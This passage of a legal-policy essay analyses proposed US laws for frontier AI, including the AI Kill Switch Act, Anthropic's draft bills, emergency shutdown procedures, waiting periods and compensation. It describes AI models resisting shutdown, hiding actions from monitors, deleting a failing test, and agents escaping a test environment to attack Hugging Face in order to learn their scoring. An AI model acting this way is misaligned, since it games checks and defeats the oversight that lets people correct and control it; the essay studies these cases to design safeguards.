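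Supporters can also say that compute thresholds give clear notice. Ferzan explains that legislators often prefer a speed limit to an instruction to drive safely, because drivers then know what the law forbids. A limit of 10^26 operations is similarly precise, and nobody would exceed it by accident. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach it. A federal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would also keep the limit stable, since the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition but only Congress could approve it. The New York licensing bill gives far less notice, because its definition of high risk includes any advanced system whose capabilities can significantly harm someone's "emotional" or "psychological" interests, which might describe almost any chatbot.

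Clear notice makes punishment fairer but does not justify it, since even a law against wearing green hats could give clear notice. The threshold must also track danger, which it will do less well as small models improve. Legislators may be no better than developers at judging such risks, and they may respond to a recent scandal or to lobbying. If Congress were slow to update the threshold, the law could punish companies with harmless large models and miss companies with dangerous small ones.

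Using criminal law too readily is also a danger. In 1995 Husak cited an estimate that prosecutors could already enforce more than 300,000 federal regulations through the criminal courts. Petter Asp, whose essay Walen discusses, thinks a preoccupation with prevention leads people to ask what works instead of what deserves punishment.

Legislatures could avoid the stigma of conviction by using civil fines, as Germany does for many regulatory breaches. Duff and Marshall accept this as an option but prefer a criminal law that can deal with minor wrongs proportionately. The Model Penal Code, for example, has a category of "violations" for which courts can impose only fines and other civil penalties. But a civil label has a disadvantage for defendants. In hearings under the New York licensing bill, officials would have to prove their case only on the balance of evidence, whereas a criminal court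 requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The European Court of Human Rights decides for itself whether a charge is criminal, so European governments cannot always remove a defendant's protections by relabelling a punishment.

A fine seems enough for a developer that trained a harmless model without a licence, provided the fine exceeds what the developer gained by not waiting for one. Prison is easier to justify for executives who hide a failed test or knowingly release a dangerous model, because that conduct is blameworthy apart from the missing licence. Concealing a training run is closer to hiding a test than to missing a deadline, since officials cannot check a model they do not know exists.

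## Emergency powers to block or shut down a model

Prosecutors may need months or years to win a fine or a prison sentence, so punishment cannot stop a model that is doing damage now. An emergency power lets officials order the developer to block or shut down the model at once. But it is easier to abuse than ordinary regulation, because officials act against one company at short notice, often on evidence that nobody outside government has examined.

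A legislature that creates an emergency power to block or shut down a model has to define the trigger, meaning what must happen or threaten to happen before anyone may act. It also has to decide who may act, how strong the evidence must be, which orders are allowed, whether an appeal suspends an order, and when a court reviews it. Two proposals from 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act and a draft bill by Anthropic, differ on almost all of these points.

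### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend a suspicious account. It would cover models built with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, if the developer also earns at least $500 million a year from the technology and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar.

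The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill sets no standard of proof for that determination. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could suspend a single account or shut the model down completely.

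Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no injury. They occur when a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring system, or enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

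There is good reason to let officials act on some of these events before anyone gets hurt, because a model that hides its actions from monitoring has disabled the system that would have revealed the next problem. But the wording also covers trivial cases. If a coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code, it has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. On a literal reading, the Secretary could find an incident involving almost any widely used model. The proportionality rule would limit what the Secretary could order over a deleted test, but an official who wanted a favour from the developer could still threaten an investigation.

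In another respect the trigger is too narrow, because the incident must already have happened. If a developer's own tests showed that a model could help amateurs make a pathogen, and the company planned to release it tomorrow, Homeland Security could do nothing under the emergency clause. The sponsors describe a broader power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm" and presents the bill as a remedy for the Commerce Department's awkward use of an export law against two Anthropic models in June. The office explains that those models had advanced hacking capabilities, but having such capabilities does not count as a covered incident under the bill.

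A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company may also petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order. A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That maximum is roughly 15 times the amount the smallest company covered by the bill earns from its technology, about $1.4 million a day, so even a company certain of winning in court would have to obey first.

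A developer's best protection would therefore be a quick ruling from the D.C. Circuit. The bill does not prevent that court from suspending an order while it considers the case, since the rule against a stay applies only to the request for reconsideration. But the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

Lieu's office also presents the bill as a response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn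 how the evaluators would score them.

Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* notes that the agents did this during a cybersecurity evaluation. The setting matters because the bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming here means adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. The exclusion is sensible in itself, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and companies would do less testing if every bad result could lead to a shutdown order.

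OpenAI could argue that a cybersecurity evaluation is structured testing, so the exclusion covers whatever the agents did during it. The government could reply that Hugging Face was not part of the test, so the attack on its computers took place outside it. The bill's definition of red-teaming gives the government some support because it includes a controlled environment, and an environment is hardly controlled once the agents have left it. However, the bill defines red-teaming as one type of structured testing, distinguished partly by that controlled environment, so OpenAI could infer that "other structured testing" does not need one.

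The government's reading seems better, because the reason for protecting tests does not apply to attacks on bystanders. If a court accepted it, the rest of the case would be fairly easy. Officials would not have to prove $100 million in damage, because breaking into another company to learn about a scoring system is a goal OpenAI did not intend. But in one of the two cases the sponsors cite, the power would depend on a disputed preposition, which they presumably did not intend. They could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion once a model acts on a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test.

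### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's draft bill grew out of the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, eight days after OpenAI issued its own proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the two differ sharply because the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a model, while Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed.

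Under the proposed framework, a government agency could act on any of four violations. The first three are failing to publish required reports or complete an independent evaluation, using an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, and giving the evaluator too little time or access. The fourth occurs when the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation shows a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place. The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

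Anthropic offered several ways to keep this agency from overreaching. Under "court enforcement", the agency would have to sue instead of imposing the remedy itself. If a catastrophe was imminent, the law could fast-track the lawsuit or allow a provisional order that lapsed after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. Developers would also have the right to equal treatment and expedited court review. Anthropic said legislators could mix and match these options, and admitted that there was much room for debate.

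Cabined discretion lets officials act only on a danger that an outside evaluator has already found, which makes it harder for them to invent one to punish a company they dislike. Its weakness is that officials with secret intelligence about a planned attack could not act on that intelligence if the evaluator had found nothing.

### The October draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would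 ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred, often with no injury required | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause |
| Decision maker | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
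| Standard of proof | None set for the Secretary | Commerce must make a detailed case, and the judge decides without deferring to it |
| Permitted orders | Any proportionate action, from suspending an account to a full shutdown | Suspension of the model |
| Effect of an appeal | A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order | The company need not appeal to keep operating before the judge rules |
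| Court review | D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days after the order | District court, before any order |

Suppose a malfunctioning model has killed 30 people and will probably kill 20 more next week. Homeland Security could shut it down under the Kill Switch Act, but Anthropic's draft would not allow a shutdown because the expected toll is below its thresholds. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the same thresholds appear in California law. California uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for, so a high threshold there only limits paperwork, while in Anthropic's draft it limits when anyone can stop a model.

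*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the June framework into legislative language. But the draft did not follow the framework closely. In June, Anthropic mentioned imminence only as a reason to let officials act before a court had ruled. By October, it had become a condition for blocking a model at all. A developer that skipped its independent evaluation could have faced a ban on new deployments under the framework, but that failure alone would not be enough for a ban under the draft.

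The evaluator's role also changed. Under cabined discretion, an evaluator's finding of significant risk would have given the agency grounds to act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that under the draft, Commerce would have to make its own case, independent of any evaluator's findings, and the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluator. Evaluators would still have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. But they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Auditors doing cheap audits may find nothing to report, which would leave Commerce with little reason to go to court.

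Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, has a different objection. The draft would require the judge to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. Anthropic could reply that the judge would reach this stage only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, and so would already have considered the danger. That is a fair answer, but a judge may still give extra weight to the harms the statute lists.

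The ban on action by anyone else is harder to defend. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. If Commerce failed to act because it had misjudged the evidence, or because the developer had friends in the administration, nobody else could. In the June framework, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as rigorous as its own strongest proposals. After the criticism, Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

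Hashim attributes the draft's caution to the government's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year. That may be right, but it does not make the caution foolish. Requiring a judge's approval would give developers a neutral decision maker, which *Salerno* required for detention and the FRONTIER Act lacks. The draft is weak because it combines this safeguard with very narrow conditions for using the power and gives one department sole authority to use it.

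### The Senate draft and Amodei's November proposal

Senate negotiators were working on a third version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) names John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar as the senators running the talks. Their bill would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, which suggests that the government would decide first and the company would have to sue. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to sue. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

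In November, Amodei (2026) went much further than his company's draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out principles for legislation, including compulsory testing and a waiting period before companies use new models for AI research. The government would be able to block both commercial releases and internal training or use that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". It would have to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

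This proposal drops the requirement of imminent risk and covers models that no customer has used. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes it as close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run "even absent an imminent risk". But a developer would not need permission to start training unless Congress added that requirement, so the proposal is better described as a standing power to stop training.

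Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. A process can help by making officials write down their reasons and answer the developer's evidence, even if experts still disagree about the result. But measurement cannot settle which risks are "unacceptable", so Congress would have to decide how much risk is too much or leave that decision to the agency.

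### Why emergency powers require imminence

The imminence requirement comes from the law of self-defence, which traditionally allows deadly force only against an attack that is about to happen. In 1985 Judy Norman shot her husband, who had abused her for years, while he slept. The Supreme Court of North Carolina held that she could not claim self-defence because a sleeping man posed no imminent threat. The rule has a purpose, though many people find the result harsh. An attack that has nearly begun leaves evidence others can check, such as a raised weapon. A forecast about next month depends on more guesses, and in the meantime the attacker may change his mind or the police may step in.

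If a Secretary must identify a particular attack or release that will happen within days, a judge can soon find out whether the claim was true. If the Secretary may instead cite any unacceptable risk, there will always be something to cite, and the claim may never be proved wrong. Requiring imminence therefore protects developers that have annoyed the government, as well as those whose models merely frighten people.

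Critics of requiring that harm be imminent worry about dangers that never look urgent. If a model had a 1% chance each month of causing a catastrophe, the chance on any given day would be about one in 3,000, so an official could never honestly call the harm imminent. Over three years, the chance would be about 30%. A model might also insert small weaknesses into the software of thousands of companies, or pass a hidden flaw to the next model it helps to train. By the time anyone saw an attack coming, it might be too late to remove the cause.

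In aviation, for example, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. That is roughly one every three years, so no particular flight looked likely to crash, and the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

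Robinson, the critic of American recklessness statutes, gives an example that suggests why a rule requiring immediate danger can fail. A ship's crew finds a slow leak soon after leaving port, and the captain refuses to turn back. The ship will be safe for two days, but by then it will be too far from land to return. It seems absurd to make the crew wait until then to use force. The Model Penal Code avoids the problem by asking whether force is immediately necessary, not whether the threat is immediate. The situation is similar when a developer is about to publish model weights, because the last chance to prevent harm may come well before the harm itself.

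Anthropic's draft might cover this case, since it requires an imminent "risk" and a court could decide that the risk begins when the model is released. Because the wording leaves this unclear, Congress could write an explicit last-chance rule. It would then have to prevent officials from calling every release the last chance, for example by requiring them to show that they could not withdraw or restrict the model later. Officials could show this for published weights, but usually not for a hosted model.

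If harm may come tonight, officials have no time to hear the developer before stopping a model. If it may come over three years, they have time for a hearing and no excuse for skipping it, but they may still have good reason to stop the model afterward. Congress could therefore make imminence a condition of acting before a hearing, as Anthropic suggested in June, and let officials restrain a model after a full hearing if there is strong evidence of a serious but gradual danger.

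### Aircraft, recalls and injunctions

American aviation law already works in roughly this way. The FAA must normally tell a certificate holder the charges and hear an answer before suspending the certificate, and an appeal puts the suspension on hold. In an emergency, the suspension takes effect at once. The holder then has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency, and the reviewing body has five days to decide. A company has 60 days to take a final order to a federal appeals court. These deadlines match those in the AI Kill Switch Act so closely that its drafters may have copied them.

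The emergency procedure for AI developers lacks the most important part of the aviation procedure, which is independent review. An airline's request for review goes to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA. An AI developer's request would go back to the Secretary who issued the order. Officials are usually reluctant to admit a mistake within a week of making it, particularly if silence has the same effect as a refusal. The aviation board must also decide the main appeal within 60 days, while an AI developer could spend that time just preparing its petition to the D.C. Circuit.

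Aviation provides a precedent for acting on an incident that killed nobody. In 2024, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737-9 the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. The planes shared a design, so one failure was evidence about all of them. That inference is stronger for copies of a model, which share the same weights, though users may connect the copies to very different tools. However, regulators can ground planes over a particular part and let them fly again after an inspection, whereas nobody may know which part of a model produced an unwanted goal.

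Product safety law offers a closer precedent for Anthropic's approach. If the Consumer Product Safety Commission thinks a product is imminently hazardous, it can ask a federal court to order a seizure or a recall. It can also order a recall itself for a substantial hazard, even if it is not imminent, after giving the manufacturer a hearing. Food law is quicker, since the FDA can order a company to stop distributing dangerous food immediately, provided it offers an informal hearing within two days. Shutting down a hosted model could be faster than any of these recalls, because the developer does not have to retrieve anything from customers. But it would also interrupt every user at once, including hospitals or utilities that had come to rely on the model. The Kill Switch Act sensibly requires the Secretary, when writing the shutdown rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and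 the possibility of moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

Courts can act quickly too, which weakens the complaint that going to a judge takes too long. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the other side could be heard. The order normally lasts no more than 14 days. For a longer preliminary injunction, the judge hears both parties and considers who is likely to win, whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without the order, the balance of hardships and the public interest. Congress could answer Calvin's objection by adopting that test, since it requires the judge to weigh the harm on both sides. Expertise is a harder problem than speed, because a judge would still need help to understand a disputed safety test overnight.

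### A hearing before or after the order

The Supreme Court's usual method for deciding when the government must hold a hearing comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). After reviewing medical reports, officials told George Eldridge, who received disability benefits, that they thought his disability had ended. They let him reply in writing, then stopped the payments and offered him a full hearing only afterwards. The Court held that this was constitutional after weighing how much the decision mattered to Eldridge, how likely the procedure was to produce mistakes and how far a fuller hearing would reduce them, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra hearings.

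A company has a lot of money at stake in running its model, but its need is less pressing than a person's need to eat. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. Most developers can survive a week without one model. However, the disability recipient in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) would have received the benefits he had missed if he had won his hearing, while a developer has no similar right to recover lost sales. Customers may lose more than the company does, and they have no part in the proceedings.

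The risk of error is a stronger argument for hearing the developer early. The Court trusted written medical reports in Eldridge's case because doctors examine disabilities routinely. AI tests are newer and more disputed, and the developer may know at once that an alarming result came from a faulty set-up and could tell officials by telephone. Even when officials cannot wait for a full hearing, they could usually send the developer the evidence and allow a few hours for a reply, much as Eldridge could respond in writing before his payments stopped.

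The government's interest depends on how quickly harm might occur. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, h the expected harm for each day that a dangerous model keeps running, and c what people lose each day if officials stop a safe one. If the model runs during the hearing, the expected cost is p × h a day. If officials stop it first, the cost is (1 − p) × c. Ignoring any benefits from a dangerous model, they should act first when

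p × h > (1 − p) × c.

In the earlier example of false positives, 9 of 58.5 flagged models were dangerous, so the probability p that a flagged model is dangerous is about 15%. If a safe model brings its users $10 million of benefit a day (c), officials should act before the hearing only if a dangerous one would cause more than $55 million of expected harm a day. A one-in-1,000 chance each day of a $100 billion disaster amounts to $100 million a day, which justifies acting first. If the same one-in-1,000 chance is spread over a year, the expected harm is about $270,000 a day and the hearing should come first. Hansson's doubts about averaging rare disasters apply here, but the comparison shows why imminence matters so much in deciding whether to act before the hearing. The argument for waiting is weaker before a launch, when nobody yet depends on the model and c is mostly the cost of a short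 delay.

The Supreme Court has let officials act before holding a hearing in real emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors stop a mine immediately if it threatened public safety, partly because the operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An emergency order against an AI model would probably survive on the same reasoning, but the Kill Switch Act gives the company no early hearing before anyone except the Secretary. If courts treated a model's outputs as speech, the *Freedman* safeguards would make that omission more serious.

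Congress could fix the bill without delaying the first order. It could let the Secretary stop a model immediately, require the government to bring its evidence to a judge within, say, 72 hours, and end the order automatically if the government missed that deadline. The Secretary's failure to act would then lift the order instead of counting against the developer. If the developer was about to publish the model's weights, the judge could keep the release on hold until the hearing ended.

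## How long a restraint may last and what the restrained are owed

After a judge upholds an emergency order against a model, someone still has to decide when the order ends. A prison sentence has a limit because it should be in proportion to the crime. A preventive restraint isn't punishment for a crime, so it needs some other limit. If danger is its only justification, it should end when the danger does. Until then, it may cost a careful developer a great deal of money, and someone has to bear that loss.

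### Foucha v. Louisiana

Louisiana charged Terry Foucha with aggravated burglary and illegally firing a gun. In 1984 a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to a psychiatric hospital. Four years later, a hospital panel reported that he had shown no sign of mental illness since his admission and recommended releasing him on conditions. A doctor testified that Foucha had probably suffered a temporary drug-induced psychosis and had recovered. But he had been in several fights at the hospital and had an antisocial personality, which the doctor considered untreatable but not a disease. The doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Foucha was safe. Louisiana law required Foucha to prove that he was not dangerous, and because he could not, the trial court sent him back to the hospital.

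In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four. Louisiana had committed Foucha as someone both mentally ill and dangerous, so it could hold him only while he remained both. The majority relied on a 1975 ruling about a harmless patient, whose confinement "could not constitutionally continue after that basis no longer existed". It also cited *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), in which Indiana had committed a deaf man until he became fit to stand trial, although no treatment could make him fit. The Court ruled that the state could hold him on that ground only long enough to find out whether he would become fit.

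The decision requires a state to keep to the reason it gave for confining someone, or to prove a new reason in a new proceeding. Danger alone was therefore not enough to hold Foucha, whom the state courts still thought dangerous. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote completed the majority, stressed that the decision covered only Louisiana's broad scheme and left open whether narrower laws would be constitutional. Five years later, the Court upheld one such law in *Hendricks*.

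Applying *Foucha* to AI is an inference, and courts would probably not require it, because the case rests on freedom from physical confinement. The rule would still be a sensible one to write into a statute. Suppose officials suspend a model because it can help amateurs make a pathogen, and the developer removes that ability. The officials may still distrust the company because its data centre is badly protected. They should then lift the order and make a separate case about security. Otherwise, they could keep the order in place indefinitely by raising a new problem each time the developer fixed one.

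### Ending an order

The simplest way to end a restraint is to give it an expiry date, like the 45-day and 90-day limits in the FRONTIER Act. If officials forget about the order or lose interest, the restraint ends. But an expiry date protects the developer much less if officials can renew the order easily. If a harmless model has a 50% chance of being cleared at each 90-day renewal decision, it will be off the market for 180 days on average. If the chance is 20%, the average is 450 days.

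Periodic review makes someone look at the evidence again, but its value depends on who looks and who has to prove what. Foucha got a review, with a hearing and medical witnesses, and lost it because the burden of proof was on him. A review by the official who issued the order may be equally useless.

A legislature could also require stronger proof as time passes. Adequate evidence might justify an order for 45 days. A longer order would require officials to show that the danger was more likely than not, and after six months they would need clear and convincing evidence. This seems fair because the developer's losses grow each day, while officials have had time to run better tests and can no longer plead urgency. But some dangers stay hard to prove however long officials investigate, particularly if a model can detect that it is being tested, and a rising standard would eventually end the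 restraint on such a model. A developer could also obstruct the tests and wait for the standard to rise, so any time during which it refuses access should not count towards these periods.

For AI, the most useful device is probably a stated path to release, which sets out what the developer must fix and which test will show that it has succeeded. Foucha had no such path because his doctor thought his personality could not change, whereas a developer can retrain its model. The developer should also be able to ask for release if events outside its control mean that the order prevents much less harm than before. This could happen if hospitals repair the software flaw that the model could exploit, or if ten equally capable models become free to download.

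### A wait that requires no finding

A fixed waiting period ends on a known date and does not depend on evidence against anyone. Amodei's November plan includes testing, powers to block models, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable frontier model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The plan would apply to every company at or near the frontier, as Parekh notes, so smaller developers would be exempt.

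The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei describing a spectrum. It runs from models writing code for filtering data, as they have for years, to a model building its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says no model can do the latter yet and considers it dangerous for any company to try.

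The main gain from a common rule is fairness. Officials do not have to predict which developer will behave badly, so no company gets a reputation for being dangerous, and no official can invent a finding to punish an enemy. The rule also protects companies that would like to slow down but fear losing ground. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) takes the gap between this and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of investor pressure. OpenAI published an essay on the same day that, according to Parekh, named no waiting period. Häggström rejects competition as an excuse and argues that a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay regardless of what its rivals do.

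A fixed 90-day wait delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and the company may use the dangerous one on day 91 even if nobody has finished testing it. Because the wait helps only if testers use it, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes allowing only safety testing during that time. The wait would start when the company gave an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The required wait might be 10 days at first and later rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that arise when many agents work together. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a harmful model already causing damage.

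These refinements bring back some of the judgement that a fixed wait is supposed to avoid. Someone must decide which models are capable enough to count, and someone must penalise a developer that wrongly leaves one out. An agency that can extend the wait could also pressure companies, unless every extension applied to all of them.

Amodei has argued that gaining even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the proposed wait would probably gain much less. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation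 of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. They are a reason to doubt that 60 days is long enough, but not a reason to reject waiting periods in general.

*Foucha* also suggests that a rule of this kind should expire every few years, so that Congress has to decide whether the danger still justifies it. The wait is not based on a finding about any particular company, so no company can show that the reason for its own wait has gone.

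### Nozick's principle of compensation

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asks what a community owes to people whom it stops from taking risks. He gives the example of an epileptic who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Nobody can tell in advance which epileptic drivers will be harmless, so the community may forbid them all to drive. But Nozick sees no reason why the driver should bear the whole burden of other people's ignorance. A person who cannot drive is at a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars, and Nozick argues that those who gain security from the ban must make up for that disadvantage.

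Nozick thinks the public owes people only the extra cost that a ban imposes on them. If someone with epilepsy is banned from driving and spends $9,000 a year on taxis, when a car would have cost $6,000, the public owes them $3,000 a year. Having to pay also tests whether the ban is worthwhile. If the public values the extra safety at less than the ban costs the people it disadvantages, it will not want to pay, and Nozick thinks it should then allow the activity.

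Nozick argues that a community may have a right to forbid an activity only on condition that it compensates the people it restrains. He anticipates the objection that the community either has a right to forbid the activity and owes nothing, or has no such right and should stop interfering. His position is at least coherent, since governments may take land for a road on the same condition.

A more serious difficulty is that Nozick never defines disadvantage. At first he limits the principle to activities that almost everyone engages in, such as driving. But almost any activity can seem ordinary or strange depending on its description. Playing Russian roulette on someone can be described as having fun, and training a frontier model as running a business. Nozick therefore compares the person's position with a normal one, but he doesn't say what is normal. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition,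 and no-fault motor insurance*, infers that the measure must be objective. Someone who loves hunting down criminals personally is worse off when the state forbids it, but Nozick would not count the lost thrill as a disadvantage. Similarly, the founders' belief that they were saving the world would not entitle a developer to extra compensation.

Handfield also shows that whether a person is owed payment depends on why they want to take the risk. Someone who threatens to play Russian roulette on you only so that you will pay them to stop is owed nothing. A start-up that announced a reckless training run to get paid for cancelling it would also be owed nothing. Most developers want to sell models, so Nozick's principle would at least apply to them.

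The exception to compensation that matters most for AI is for people who had no right to the activity in the first place. You need not compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on you, even if he enjoys it. Nor must a factory's neighbours compensate its owner for forbidding an unusually dangerous process. If McCarthy is right that an unjustified risk violates people's rights, a reckless developer is owed no compensation either. A careful developer is more like the epileptic, but only up to a point. Nozick thinks a manufacturer that loses its most profitable option is not disadvantaged if it has other profitable ones. A developer that can keep selling last year's model would therefore be owed little or nothing.

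A small company with one product has a better claim to compensation. Nozick suggests that someone who can earn a living only by a dangerous process might deserve compensation if it is banned. A start-up's staff, however, can usually find other work. He also argues that when the law bars people from an activity because they cannot afford insurance, the community must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages, and they can spend the money on the insurance. By this reasoning, a government that made liability insurance compulsory for AI developers might have to subsidise it for some small ones.

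### What 90 days cost

Suppose a new model would earn its developer an extra $2 billion a year in profit for 18 months, until better models replaced it. If officials hold back only this model for 90 days while rivals keep to their schedules, the developer loses 90 days of that profit, or about $490 million. If a general rule delays every company by 90 days, the 18 months start later but last just as long. The developer then receives the same $3 billion 90 days late, which costs it about $70 million at an interest rate of 10% a year. Any idle staff and computers would add to either loss.

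A delay that applies to everyone thus costs each company much less, which is another argument for fixed waits. Amodei's version would cost even less in the short run, because a company could sell the new model while it waited to use it for research. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the company's 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, The Straits Times reports. Other news may explain the rise, but investors evidently did not panic.

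Users may lose more than the developer. If a model would bring its users $10 million of benefit a day, delaying its release by 90 days costs them $900 million. That is $9 each for 100 million users, so nobody would bother to claim it. Nozick noticed the same problem with pollution that costs each person 20 cents.

A delay can help some smaller companies and badly hurt others. The framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that exceed a computing threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If a waiting period used the same limits, a small competitor could catch up while the leaders waited. But a newcomer that exceeded the computing and research spending limits would also have to wait, and it would have no older models to sell in the meantime. Small firms that build their products on a large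 developer's model would also suffer if officials held that model back.

Patients could lose the most from a restraint on AI developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose a future cure would save 100,000 lives a year. If a restraint delayed it by 90 days, about 25,000 people would die whom the cure would have saved. To save lives overall, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

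That calculation probably overstates the loss, because clinical trials take years and delaying a model by 90 days might not delay a cure by as long. Under Amodei's plan, medical researchers could also use a new model during the wait, so the delay would harm patients only by slowing progress on later models. Still, nobody can compensate a patient who dies before a cure arrives, and a legislature has to consider those deaths before it imposes a delay.

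### Quarantine, cattle and cedar trees

The law does not follow Nozick consistently. Americans in quarantine have no general right to compensation. Germany replaces the lost earnings of people in quarantine, in full for the first six weeks, but pays nothing to those who could have avoided quarantine by having a recommended vaccination.

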